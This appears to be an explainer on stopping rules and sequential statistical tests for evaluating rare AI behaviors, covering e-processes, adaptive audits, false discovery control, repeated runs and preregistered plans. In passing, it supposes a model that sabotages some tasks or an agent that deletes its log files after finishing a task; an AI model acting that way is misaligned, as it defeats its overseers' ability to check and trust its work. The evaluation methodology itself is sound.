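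Suppose 1% of ordinary prompts concern one topic, and the model misbehaves on 10% of those and on no others, so its true rate of misbehavior is 0.1%. An auditor samples ordinary prompts until the model first misbehaves, which takes 1,000 samples on average, and then samples 1,000 more prompts on the same topic. The auditor finds about 101 cases in 2,000 samples, a rate of about 5%, which is fifty times the true rate. A valid stopping rule can't correct this error, because it comes from how the auditor chose the prompts. Weights like those used in importance sampling could correct it, but only if the auditor knew how likely the search was to pick each prompt, and an auditor following hunches doesn't know those probabilities.

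*CART* (2026) describes an automated system that uses each test to help choose the next. The system found more failures than replaying a fixed set of prompts did, for every model where the comparison was possible. According to the paper, these results don't estimate failure rates in real deployment.

Kaur points out that a high success rate doesn't make a search informative either. The red-team campaign described earlier would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones, so a failed campaign shifted the odds ninefold. If it would succeed against 85% of safe models, one failed campaign would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and five in a row by a factor of less than eight.

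### Testing the model and the auditor

An adaptive search can still support a valid test if the hypothesis isn't about an average. Siyu Zhou, Patrick Vossler and colleagues propose two such hypotheses in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

The model's null hypothesis is that every subgroup making up at least a set share of inputs (5% in the experiments) scores at or above some threshold on average. The auditor's null hypothesis is that, within a budget of *m* samples, the auditor's search will settle on a subgroup below that threshold. Rejecting the first hypothesis means the model has failed, and rejecting the second means the model has passed this particular audit.

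Each hypothesis has its own e-process, the running wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the hypothesis. Suppose the null hypothesis for a model is that it answers at least 85% of inputs correctly in every subgroup. Before each sample, the auditor picks a subgroup, using any earlier results, and draws a random input from it. If the auditor bets that the subgroup's accuracy is 60%, a wrong answer multiplies the wealth by 40/15, or 2.67, and a right answer multiplies it by 60/85, or 0.71. If the null hypothesis is true, this bet is fair or unfavorable whichever subgroup the auditor picks, so the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the auditor finds a subgroup that is 60% accurate and keeps sampling from it, the wealth reaches 20 after roughly 20 answers.

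The auditor rarely knows the failure rate in advance or finds the weak subgroup right away. The more powerful versions of the paper's test therefore estimate the rate from earlier answers and save part of the stake for bets that begin later.

The auditor has to draw prompts at random within each subgroup. An auditor who hand-picked prompts could reject the model's null because of a few isolated failures, even if every subgroup of 5% met the threshold. For rare behaviors, the threshold also has to be very high. If the hit rate is 0.1% and all the hits fall within the same 5% of prompts, the hit rate there is only 2%, so a threshold of 98% or lower would miss it. With a threshold of 99.9%, an auditor who already knew the right subgroup could reject the model's null after a little over 100 samples on average.

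The test of the auditor's null begins at sample *m*, and its wealth grows with each right answer. If the auditor bets on 95% accuracy against the 85% threshold, the wealth reaches 20 after 27 right answers in a row.

Starting this test earlier wouldn't help. The paper proves that a valid test's chance of correctly passing the model before sample *m* is no higher than its permitted chance of passing it wrongly. This is because two searches can pick the same subgroups and get the same answers up to sample *m* − 1, after which one moves to a weak subgroup and stays there while the other never finds one. A test that ends before sample *m* can't distinguish them. So with a budget of 40, a perfect record over 39 samples is not enough to pass the model.

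The auditor can run both tests together without correcting for multiple testing, because the two null hypotheses can't both be true. If the model has no weak subgroup, no search can settle on one. But a model may have a weak subgroup that this search would never find. Passing the audit is therefore evidence that no weak subgroup exists only if the search would eventually find any that did and the budget is large enough.

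### Weak auditors pass flawed models

The first experiment used GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The researchers simulated the right and wrong answers, so they knew where the weakness was. Accuracy in biology and physics stayed at or above the 85% threshold. Accuracy in chemistry was 25–40%, 50–75% or 60–77% in the three versions with a weak spot, and 92–96% in a fourth version. They ran each setting 100 times with a budget of 40 and a maximum of 250 samples.

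An auditor who knew where the weakness was could reject the model's null with as few as 15 to 25 samples. Auditors who didn't know but learned from each answer did less well, though much better than those who followed a sampling plan fixed in advance. Under the fixed plans, the flawed model often passed. An auditor who samples evenly across subjects never concentrates on chemistry, so the test correctly rejects the claim that the search will settle on a weak subgroup. But readers may mistake that pass for a sign that the model is sound.

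When the model had no weak spot, every method usually passed it. The better searches needed more samples to pass it, because they kept returning to the questions that were hardest for the model. Budgets of 10 and 70 gave similar results.

The second experiment used a working system that extracts social information, such as housing problems and substance use, from clinical notes. Human experts had labeled 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with the experts 88% of the time, above the threshold of 83%, but agreement fell below the threshold in 11 categories and was only 58% in the worst. Over 40 repetitions of up to 400 samples each, the best adaptive method detected the weakness most often and with the fewest samples, apart from an auditor who already knew some weak categories. The adaptive method had learned to sample more often from categories where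 the system was less accurate.

This shows that the search can find weaknesses in these notes, but 81 notes are a small sample for drawing conclusions about new patients. The failures were also hundreds of times more common than one in 1,000. When auditors write their own prompts instead of drawing them from real use, a weak spot that covers 5% of those prompts may cover far less of what users ask.

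### Searching for many behaviors at once

An evaluator may also search for many behaviors in the same transcripts. If the evaluator tests each of 200 behaviors at the 5% level and none is present, they should expect up to ten false alarms on average. The right correction depends on what the evaluator wants to claim.

| Method for 200 behaviors | Wealth required | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
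| No correction | 20 for each behavior | One behavior chosen before testing is present |
| Bonferroni | 4,000 for each behavior | Every behavior reported is present, with at most a 5% chance of any mistake |
| e-BH | 4,000/*k* for each of *k* behaviors | On average, at most 5% of the behaviors reported are false |
| Averaging | 20 on average over all 200 | At least one behavior is present |

Here a behavior is "present" if its hit rate is above the limit in the null hypothesis. The Bonferroni method divides the 5% error rate by the number of behaviors. With 200 behaviors, this raises the wealth needed for each one from 20 to 4,000. Under the earlier bet on a rate of 1% against a limit of 0.1%, each hit multiplies wealth by 10, so each behavior needs at least four hits instead of two.

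Averaging can reject the hypothesis that all 200 behaviors are absent, but it doesn't identify which one is present. It succeeds whenever Bonferroni does, since a single wealth of 4,000 brings the average to at least 20. It also succeeds if ten behaviors each reach 400, although none of them would pass the Bonferroni limit. Choe and Ramdas (2025) explain in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* that averaging is valid however the tests depend on one another, provided they all use the same information. Multiplying isn't valid under every kind of dependence. If two behaviors always occur together, one bad transcript multiplies each wealth by 10, and their product counts the same event twice.

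The correction for clean results also depends on the claim. If a developer will claim that all 200 rates are below 0.1% only when every behavior passes, and will otherwise claim nothing, 2,995 clean samples are enough, because any behavior with a rate of 0.1% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing. A developer who wants to clear behaviors one by one, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly clearing any of them, needs 8,290 clean samples. In both cases, the developer can use the same samples for all 200 behaviors if the grader checks each transcript for every behavior.

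The e-BH method controls the false discovery rate, which is the average share of reported findings that are false. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models look for patterns in other models' outputs, such as dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. When the searching model simply judged which patterns were real, the false discovery rate ranged from about 40% to 95%, depending on the method.

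The researchers then spent half the budget on the search and the other half on testing its findings with new queries. They applied e-BH with a 10% limit on the false discovery rate. The rate fell to around 10%, but the number of true discoveries fell by 36% on average. Because nobody has a complete list of a model's real behaviors, the researchers estimated both figures by trying to reproduce each finding with 100 new queries.

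Part of the loss arises because e-BH requires the evaluator to set a maximum number of behaviors in advance. If the plan allows for 200 and the search tests only 50, the strongest finding still needs a wealth of 4,000 at the 5% level, instead of 1,000. The new method, DISCO, uses the number of behaviors actually tested. To keep that number from depending too closely on lucky results, one version gives the program that picks the next behavior only a rough category for the evidence so far. DISCO made more true discoveries than the methods it was compared with at the same 10% limit.

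An evaluator needs none of these corrections to report a single confirmed sighting.

### Stopping one test because of another

With e-BH, collecting more data can remove a finding. Suppose an evaluator tests two behaviors at the 5% level. Reporting only one requires a wealth of at least 40 for that behavior, and reporting both requires at least 20 for each. If the wealths are 30 and 15, and more samples change them to 15 and 30, the evaluator can't report either behavior at either time. If the evaluator had stopped testing the first behavior at 30 and continued testing the second, they could have reported both.

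Using the highest wealth that each behavior has reached can push the false discovery rate above its limit. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide, 2025) gives an example in which the rate exceeds the limit by about 8%, for instance reaching 5.4% when the limit is 5%. The rate stayed within the limit in the paper's simulation with 200 hypotheses, but this isn't guaranteed in general. One valid correction takes the square root of the highest wealth and subtracts 1, so a peak of 441 counts as 20, which makes real effects harder to detect. The Bonferroni method needs no such correction, because its limit already covers the highest wealth each behavior reaches.

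A test can also lose its guarantee if the evaluator uses the results for one behavior to decide when to stop testing another. According to *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026), e-BH works at any stopping time if each e-process is valid for the full stream of information the evaluator sees. Choe and Ramdas broke this condition by running a test that was valid only for someone who saw a summary of the data, and stopping it when the raw data showed five zeros in a row. The null hypothesis was true, so the average wealth at stopping should have been at most 1, but it was 1.33.

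Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, give a condition that rules this out for e-processes built one sample at a time. The condition is that each response depends on the past only through the current prompt. A fixed model that starts every sample with an empty memory meets it. An agent that carries hidden notes from one task to the next may not, because its behavior on one task could reveal what it will do on another.

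### Repeated runs on one prompt

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how strongly repeated runs on the same prompt are correlated. They ran each of 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. The median correlation between runs on the same problem was 0.744.

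With *R* runs per prompt and a correlation of ρ, the number of independent samples that would be equally informative about new prompts is

total runs / (1 + (R − 1)ρ)

For the typical model, 495 runs gave about as much information about performance on new problems as 125 independent runs would have. An interval that treated all 495 runs as independent was therefore about half as wide as it should have been for predicting that performance. For performance on the same 99 problems, the interval was about twice as wide as necessary, because it counted differences in difficulty between problems as random error.

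The correlation may be quite different for a rare behavior, so an evaluator has to measure it. If the 1,000 samples in the running example came from 100 prompts with ten runs each, they would be as informative as about 526 independent samples at a correlation of 0.1, and about 130 at 0.744. In the extreme case, where each prompt either always or never provokes the behavior, 1,000 clean runs on 100 prompts exclude only rates above 3%, compared with 0.3% for independent samples.

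A betting test allows dependent samples as long as the null hypothesis holds for each new sample given all the earlier ones. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses such a test to certify that a system of AI agents completes its tasks often enough. Dependence that makes the next success less likely doesn't invalidate that test.

However, an overall success rate within the limit isn't enough. In their counterexample, the null hypothesis is that the success rate is at most 50%, and a single coin toss decides whether every task succeeds or every task fails, so the overall rate is exactly 50%. But if each success multiplies wealth by 1.5, eight successes raise it from 1 to 25.6, and the test wrongly issues a certificate half the time.

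Repeated prompts cause the same failure in a search for hits, as in the earlier example with 100 runs per prompt. Running all the prompts once before repeating any doesn't prevent this, because the results of the first round still help predict those of the second.

The simplest solution is to use a new prompt for every sample. An evaluator who wants several runs per prompt can place one bet on each prompt's average result. With the bet on 1% against 0.1%, one hit in ten runs then multiplies wealth by about 1.9, and ten hits in ten runs multiply it by 10. If the evaluator bet on each run separately, ten hits would multiply it by ten billion, even though they had learned about only one prompt. An evaluator who cares only about the average over a fixed set of prompts can instead pick one of them at random for each run. The chance of a hit is then the same every time, so separate bets are valid.

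### What a certificate covers

Certification is a conclusion about the samples already taken. Bhardwaj and colleagues showed this with their own software, which issued a certificate on the 14th task. They then fed it 340 failures in a row, and the certificate stayed in force.

This is the correct behavior for the test. It bounds the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 when the null hypothesis is true, so later losses don't undo the result. In simulations where the success rate was exactly at the limit, the software wrongly issued a certificate in at most 4.7% of 8,000 series for each of six bet sizes. But the test rejects only the hypothesis that the chance of success *never* exceeded the limit. The certificate is evidence that the system was good enough at some point in the first 14 tasks. It gives no assurance about the 15th, so an operator who looked only at the certificate would miss a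 total breakdown.

The model can also change while the evaluation is running. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 online model services over more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes across 29 of the services. When asked about suspected changes, two providers declined to give details, and one added that it makes changes regularly.

Suppose that in the running example the provider replaced the model after sample 600, and all three hits came later. The old version then has no hits in 600 samples and the new one has 3 in 400, or 0.75%, with a 95% interval from about 0.15% to 2.2%, so the pooled rate of 0.3% describes neither version. But the evaluator needs separate evidence that the model was replaced, because even if the rate never changed, all three hits would fall in the last 400 samples about 6% of the time. An evaluator who chose the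 dividing point after seeing the hits could find a suspicious pattern even more often.

Detecting later changes requires a different procedure. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as change-point detection, which aims to raise an alarm soon after a change without too many false alarms. An ordinary betting test is slow to detect a change because the gambler loses money while the model behaves well. Suppose a model has a hit rate of 0.1% for 10,000 samples, and the rate then rises to 1%. A gambler who has bet on 1% from the start will have so little left that reaching 20 takes about 5,000 more samples.

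A monitor can avoid this by resetting the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1. It then detects the rise after about 220 samples on average. However, the 5% limit on false alarms no longer holds, because every reset gives another chance for one. While the rate is still 0.1%, this monitor raises a false alarm about once every 7,000 samples. Requiring more wealth before an alarm makes false alarms rarer but delays the detection of a real change.

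## How much compute do stopping rules save in real evaluations?

On ordinary benchmarks, stopping rules have often cut the number of samples by more than half. They save much less in searches for rare behaviors, and a rule designed for common outcomes can stop the search before it has drawn enough samples to have a reasonable chance of finding the behavior.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

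Optstop, the tool that Pilditch released, stops sampling when it has estimated a success rate precisely enough, rather than testing a hypothesis. As results come in, it fits a Bayesian model and calculates a 97% credible interval, a range that contains the rate with 97% posterior probability. Sampling stops when this interval is narrower than a width set by the evaluator, such as 5 percentage points. A second rule fits a line to the most recent widths and stops sampling when the line is almost flat, since more samples are then adding little precision. AISI explains that if neither rule is met, sampling continues to the end of the planned budget.

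Pilditch tried the tool in nine settings, combining three kinds of score (pass or fail, a rubric from 0 to 10, and a continuous scale) with three levels of performance. Each setting had about 2,000 planned trials (ten runs on each of about 200 items). Every trial ran to completion while the tool recorded where it would have stopped, so Pilditch could compare the early score with the full one. The tool would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials, and the early score differed from the full one by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The savings were largest for continuous scores, at 93% or more, because each score carries more information than a pass or a fail.

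The savings depend heavily on the precision the evaluator asks for. In another test with 1,500 planned trials, the tool saved 92% when the interval could be up to 20 points wide and 60% when the limit was 5 points.

These comparisons show that the early score predicts the full one, but the full score can itself be wrong. In a simulation where Pilditch knew the true rates, intervals with a nominal 94% probability contained the true rate only about 80% of the time. The simulation used fixed sample sizes, so early stopping didn't cause the shortfall. Pilditch says the tool guarantees the width of an interval, not how often it contains the true rate. The paper justifies early stopping with the stopping rule principle, which doesn't guarantee error rates at a particular true rate.

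### The same rule applied to a rare behavior

The lowest success rate in the nine settings was about 5%, for GPT-3.5 Turbo on hard math problems. In that setting, the tool would have stopped after 318 trials, with a score that differed from the full evaluation's score by about 0.6 percentage points, or roughly an eighth. For a behavior with a hit rate of 0.1%, an error of the same size would be six times the rate.

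A simplified version of the width rule shows the danger. The evaluator starts from a uniform prior and stops when the middle 97% of the posterior is narrower than 5 percentage points, which happens after 81 samples if all are clean. Optstop has a safeguard for low rates that multiplies the width by five before comparing it with the limit. In the simplified version, this is the same as requiring a width below 1 percentage point.

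| Width required | Clean samples before stopping | Chance that a 0.5% behavior has appeared | Chance that a 0.1% behavior has appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 81 | 33% | 8% |
| 1 point | 416 | 88% | 34% |

The width rule also ends searches sooner when they have missed the behavior. One hit in the first 81 samples widens the interval, so the search continues to about sample 116.

Even the stricter limit allows a lot of relative uncertainty. In the running example of 3 hits in 1,000 samples, the 97% interval runs from 0.09% to 0.94%. This is less than one percentage point wide, but the upper end is about ten times the lower. Evaluators of rare behaviors need a target that depends on the rate, such as a preset number of hits or an interval whose upper end is below the tolerated rate.

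None of the nine settings activated the safeguard, which by default applies only when the estimated success rate is below 1%. Pilditch tested it in an appendix, on 2,000 synthetic trials with a success rate of 0.65%. Without the safeguard, the tool stopped after 120 trials, saving 94% of them, but estimated the rate at 2.7%, about four times too high. With it, the tool stopped after 910 trials, saving about 55%, and estimated 0.8%. Multiplying the width by 10 or 50 instead of 5 used most of the remaining trials and improved the estimate very little.

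For this check, Pilditch set the safeguard to apply below 10% instead of the default 1%. If the tool had compared the default threshold with the run's early estimate of 2.7%, the safeguard would have stayed off and the tool would have stopped at 120 trials. Anyone using optstop to look for rare behaviors should therefore raise this threshold well above the expected rate.

The model for pass-or-fail scores also restricts each item's success rate to at least about 0.25% to keep the calculation stable, so the average over all items can't be lower than that either. If the true rate is 0.1%, the interval for the group will exclude it however many samples the evaluator takes. This would also explain why the intervals in the simulation never contained a true rate of exactly 0% or 100%, although Pilditch attributes that to the lack of variation between items.

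### Savings when comparing models

Other recent work saves samples while also controlling error rates. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) replayed the results of 206 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on a benchmark of about 14,400 questions. They checked the results after every 100 questions using Stuart Pocock's 1977 group sequential design, which keeps the overall false positive rate at 5% by applying the same strict significance limit at every look, like the 1.07% limit for ten looks described earlier.

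The table shows how much of the benchmark they needed to estimate one model's score.

| Margin of error | Share of the benchmark needed |
|---|---|
| ±3 points | About 15% |
| ±2.5 points | About 20% |
| ±2 points | About 30% |
| ±1.5 points | About 50% |

They also compared 1,000 pairs of leading models, stopping each comparison when the difference became significant. This sequential test distinguished 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 questions, because it kept sampling when a pair was hard to separate.

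The error guarantee requires independent samples, a number of looks set in advance and a test statistic that roughly follows a normal distribution. The last condition is reasonable for scores on thousands of questions, but it fails when hits are rare. At a hit rate of 0.1%, a batch of 100 samples contains no hits about 90% of the time.

In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) tried to save more compute by choosing which questions to ask. Their program uses earlier models' results to predict which questions a new model will answer correctly. It then picks the questions that should narrow a confidence sequence fastest, and stops when the sequence reaches a chosen width. In simulations with 500 questions, no selection method was best in every case, and picking questions at random was often competitive. Some runs used all 500 questions without reaching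 the target width.

In one comparison, a program that chose which questions to ask did much worse than random selection, even though it knew the model's true chance of answering each question correctly. A question that the program rarely picks has to count for more when it comes up. One surprising answer to such a question could wipe out the gambler's wealth, so the gambler must keep every bet small, and the interval shrinks slowly.

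The code for these confidence sequences tests only a grid of 200 or 400 candidate success rates, which, according to the paper, isn't valid in general. With 200 candidates, the grid points are also half a percentage point apart, too far to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.4%.

A third approach reduces human labeling instead of model runs. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, ask whether an update has made a model more accurate, less accurate or, within a tolerance, neither. Both versions answer every prompt, and an AI judge predicts which answers are correct. A method called SOLD then selects prompts one at a time for a human to label. It uses the labels to correct the judge's overall estimate and bets against the hypotheses that would rule out each verdict.

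SOLD rejects a hypothesis only when its wealth reaches 40, rather than 20, which limits the chance of rejecting a true hypothesis to at most 2.5%. A wrong verdict would require rejecting one of two true hypotheses, so the total chance of error is at most 5% whenever labeling stops. In tests on two sets of real questions and answers, labeling randomly chosen prompts without the judge's help took 2.4 times as many labels as SOLD on one set and 5.4 times as many on the other. No method made a wrong decision in 28,800 runs on these data.

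The judge was useful mainly because SOLD kept checking some of its confident predictions, more often when a mistake would change the result more. In the hardest simulated case, with a judge that was 99.9% accurate, SOLD needed 518 labels. The common alternative of labeling the prompts on which the judge is least certain needed 2,743. Evaluators of rare behaviors need similar checks, because a grader may confidently mark a transcript as clean when it contains a hit.

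### Closely matched models

*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on efficient evaluation, concludes that savings depend on how hard the comparison is. Comparing models with similar scores may take almost the whole benchmark. In the study by Arviv and colleagues, the sequential test usually saved at least 60% of the samples when two models differed by more than 2 points, but typically used all of them when the difference was less than 1.2 points. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues found that when the change in accuracy exactly equaled the tolerance, most runs labeled every prompt that could affect the verdict.

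The number of samples needed to compare two models grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference between them, so halving the difference about quadruples the samples. An evaluator can avoid the longest comparisons by treating small differences as unimportant. Arviv and colleagues used a margin of 2 points, which greatly reduced the samples needed for nearly equal models. For rare behaviors, the margin has to be a ratio, because a 2-point margin would treat a model that sabotages 0.3% of tasks as equivalent to one that sabotages 0.1%, although it does so three times as often.

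Small ratios take many samples to detect. If one model's hit rate is 1.5 times the other's, 60% of the hits should come from the worse model. As in the earlier coin example, the SPRT needs about 139 hits on average to detect this. At hit rates of 0.15% and 0.10%, collecting them takes about 56,000 samples from each model. At 15% and 10%, it would take about 560.

### Very low rates

When an evaluator is testing whether a rate is low enough, stopping rules save the least compute on the safest models. For example, an evaluator who wants 2,995 clean samples, enough to exclude a rate of 0.1%, can stop early only after a hit, and the safest models are the least likely to produce one.

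| True hit rate | Average samples | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 97% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 68% |
| 0.01% | 2,588 | 14% |
| 0.001% | 2,951 | 1.5% |

Only a hit can end this test early. Testing a model that never shows the behavior therefore takes every sample, and no valid stopping rule can exclude a rate of 0.1% at this confidence level with fewer. The SPRT saved samples on good models in the earlier example because distinguishing a rate of 0.1% from 1% is easier than excluding 0.1%.

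Most published savings are also measured against a fixed sample size that may be much larger or smaller than necessary. The 2,000 trials in Pilditch's tests were ample for estimating common success rates to within a few percentage points. But 2,000 samples would be too few to rule out a hit rate of 0.1%, even if none of them showed the behavior, so a stopping rule would have no samples to save.

### Events late in a long run

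An evaluator could also try to save compute by ending individual runs early. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what this can achieve under a fixed budget. The paper considers runs of up to *K* steps whose results depend on whether a decisive event occurs, such as the agent's first failure. If the event happens early, the evaluator can end the run and use the remaining steps elsewhere. But if it can happen only at the last step, a partial run gives no information about the result.

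Suppose the evaluator wants the average result of *N* planned runs but can afford only *m* complete ones. In the worst case, the mean squared error of any estimate is at least

(N − m)(N + 2) / (6N²(m + 2))

This holds even if the evaluator uses earlier results to decide which run to continue. With 1,000 planned runs of 100 steps each and a budget of 10,000 steps, the evaluator can complete 100 runs. The formula gives 0.00147, which corresponds to a typical error of at least 3.8 percentage points. If the budget is too small to complete one run, the typical error is at least 50 points.

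The worst case covers all possible success rates, so the error can be smaller when the event is very rare. But cutting runs short is even less useful for rare events, because a run counts as clean only if it reaches the end without a hit, so almost every run has to be completed. At a hit rate of 0.1%, ending each run as soon as the behavior occurs saves less than 0.1% of the steps if all runs are the same length. Stopping every run halfway would save more, but it would miss an agent that deletes its log files only after finishing the task.

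Cheng and colleagues instead try to get more information from the same budget. They ran each task in an 880-task coding benchmark once and repeated 220 of them to see how often two runs of the same task gave different results. When the runs mostly agreed, the confidence interval could be narrower. Compared with choosing 1,100 runs at random, this gave narrower intervals on average for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of about 31%.

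### How large should a batch be?

When evaluators run samples in batches, some of the samples are unnecessary because the evidence was sufficient before the batch ended. In one of Pilditch's tests, for example, the tool would have stopped at trial 247, but the live run ended at trial 259 because other trials were already in progress.

Larger batches reduce the waiting time but waste more samples. Suppose an evaluator samples until the third hit, the true hit rate is 0.3%, and each run takes a day and costs the $200 assumed earlier. The search needs 1,000 samples on average if the evaluator takes them one at a time.

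| Runs in each batch | Average wait | Average samples | Average cost of the extra samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 days | 1,000 | $0 |
| 100 | 10.5 days | 1,050 | $10,000 |
| 500 | 2.5 days | 1,248 | $50,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 days | 1,491 | $98,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 day | 3,019 | $404,000 |

Unless the batches are very large, the average waste is about half a batch. Going from 100 runs to 500 saves eight days for about $40,000. Going from 500 to 1,000 saves only one more day and costs about $48,000.

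The evaluator should number the samples before starting them and apply the stopping rule in that order. Counting results as they arrive can badly distort the estimate if hits finish sooner than clean runs. Suppose an agent that misbehaves ends its task within an hour, while other runs take a day. If the evaluator starts 1,000 runs at once, the first three results may all be hits, which would suggest a rate of 100%. With numbered samples, the evaluator waits for every lower-numbered run to finish before determining the position of the third hit, and Haldane's formula then works as usual. A confidence sequence can also include the samples numbered after the third hit, provided the evaluator waits for the whole batch.

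Running samples in a batch wastes few of them when no early result could show that the model's rate is below the limit. To exclude a rate of 0.1%, the evaluator needs at least 2,995 samples, batched or not. If the true rate is 0.01%, running all 2,995 at once uses about 16% more samples on average than running them one at a time and stopping at the first hit. If each sample takes a day, the batch finishes in one day, while running them one at a time takes about seven years on average.

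## What should a preregistered stopping plan contain?

A preregistered stopping plan is a dated public record, made before sampling begins, of what the evaluator will measure and what will end the test. An evaluator who wants to check the results during sampling can use a group sequential design, which allows a limited number of checks and sets a stricter significance limit at each. The plan also has to settle other questions, such as which prompts to use and what to do with a run that crashes.

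### A few planned looks

Group sequential designs came from medical trials, where investigators were already checking interim results without correcting for it. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, reported a survey of 40 cancer trials. In 33 of them, the investigators analyzed the results while the trial was running, usually every four to six months. Of the 38 who answered a question about early stopping, 22 had no rule for it.

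Pocock's remedy is to use the same strict p-value limit at every look: 0.0294 for two looks, 0.0158 for five, and 0.0106 for ten, the last of which is close to McPherson's figure. Pocock illustrated this by reanalyzing a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma as if it had had five planned looks. At the last look, tumors had shrunk in 23 of 67 patients on one combination and 31 of 59 on the other. The p-value was about 0.04, which would have been significant in a single planned test but was above the limit of 0.0158.

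Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed limits that are very strict early and nearly ordinary at the end. For two looks, they are about 0.005 and 0.048. Only an overwhelming difference stops the test early, and an evaluator who reaches the final look loses very little power to the earlier looks.

The table applies these limits to the earlier comparison of two models, with looks at 20 and 40 total hits. The last two columns assume that one model's hit rate is three times the other's.

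| Design | Split needed at 20 hits | Split needed at 40 hits | False positives | Chance of detecting the difference | Average hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test at 40 hits | – | 27–13 | 3.8% | 90% | 40 |
| O'Brien and Fleming | 17–3 | 27–13 | 3.9% | 90% | 35.5 |
| Pocock | 16–4 | 28–12 | 2.5% | 83% | 31.7 |
| Limits fitted to the counts | 16–4 | 27–13 | 4.5% | 90% | 31.7 |

Pocock's limits suit measurements that vary smoothly, but hits come in whole numbers, so the published limits are stricter than necessary here and reduce power somewhat. An evaluator can instead count the possible sequences, as in the earlier sign test, and choose splits whose total false positive rate is just under 5%. The plan in the last row, which uses this method, needs about 7,900 samples from each model on average at hit rates of 0.3% and 0.1%, compared with 10,000 for the single test.

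These designs assume looks at set points, but a batch of runs may end at 16 hits instead of 20. Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved this in 1983 with a spending function, which sets how much of the 5% the evaluator may use by each stage of the test. Suppose the plan allows 40 hits and the function is 5% times the square of the fraction of hits collected. The evaluator may spend up to 1.25% by 20 hits, which is enough to stop at a 16–4 split. If the look comes at 16 hits, the limit is 0.8%, and stopping requires a 14–2 split. The evaluator can use any unspent amount at later looks.

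The timing of looks at the data may vary for any reason except the results. If an evaluator looks earlier than planned because one model is ahead, the statistical guarantee no longer holds.

### Why hits should set the schedule

Evaluators of rare behaviors should schedule looks by the number of hits, because a sample without a hit adds almost nothing to a comparison of two rare rates. If an evaluator instead plans a look after 5,000 samples from each model, and both hit rates are 0.1%, there will be 10 hits in total on average, but there could be 4 or 17. With four hits, no split between the two models is significant. If the rates are 0.01%, there will probably be one hit or none.

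Planning by hits also fixes the power in advance. Forty hits give a 90% chance of detecting a threefold difference, whether they take 10,000 samples from each model or 100,000. The evaluator doesn't have to guess the rates, but does need a cap on samples in case there are too few hits to reach the target.

A plan meant to support a claim that a behavior is very rare needs to schedule some analyses at fixed sample counts. If analyses are triggered only by occurrences of the behavior, a run with no occurrences will never trigger one.

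### Finding a behavior, then measuring it

A search for a new behavior doesn't need a stopping rule. Evaluators can follow hunches, rewrite prompts and quit at the first sighting, and a confirmed sighting still proves that the behavior is possible. To estimate how often it happens, they should draw fresh samples under a fixed plan and exclude the samples from the search.

Suppose an evaluator tries 50 wordings of a prompt, with 100 samples each, and every wording has a true hit rate of 1%. The wording with the most hits will have an observed rate of about 3.8% on average, but another 100 samples of that wording would average 1%. Since the evaluator didn't stop early, the overestimate comes entirely from picking the wording with the most hits.

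Particle physicists learned to make the same separation. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) recounts Arthur Rosenfeld's 1968 estimate that the field's graphs contained at least 100,000 potential bumps a year, any of which could be a chance fluctuation that looked like a new particle. The physicist Luis Alvarez described a program that hid an experimenter's real graph among a hundred simulated ones with no particle in them. The first experimenter to use it judged two of the simulated graphs significant and dismissed the rest, including the real one. The review recommends using automated anomaly searches only for screening, followed by a targeted test on independent data.

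The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, gives similar advice in *Best Practice*, its July 2026 guide for outside evaluators. The guide recommends dividing test items into three non-overlapping sets: a handful for exploration, typically 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final evaluation. It says mixing tuning data with final data is among the most common and consequential mistakes.

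The guide recommends choosing a sample size with a power analysis where possible and balancing the number of trials against the budget, but it gives no stopping rule. It also excludes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so it doesn't directly cover most searches for rare behaviors. Its percentages, which it calls a rule of thumb, would often leave too few items for such searches. A benchmark of 500 items would keep at most 150 for the final evaluation, and 150 samples without the behavior would rule out only rates above 2%.

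The guide advises evaluators to alternate small debugging runs with larger ones until they are confident in the setup, and to check that results are broadly in the expected range. This helps catch software faults, but without a written plan, an evaluator who expects no hits may treat the first hit as a fault and keep restarting until a run produces none.

### Cheap reruns and hidden choices

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that this kind of flexibility is especially tempting with language models, because behavioral experiments on them involve many choices and are easy to rerun. A researcher can change the prompt, model, settings or grader, get a new result within seconds, and publish it without mentioning the earlier attempts. Psychologists also have many choices to make in an experiment, but each new attempt takes time and participants, whereas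 ordinary AI benchmarks are easy to rerun but have fixed questions and scoring.

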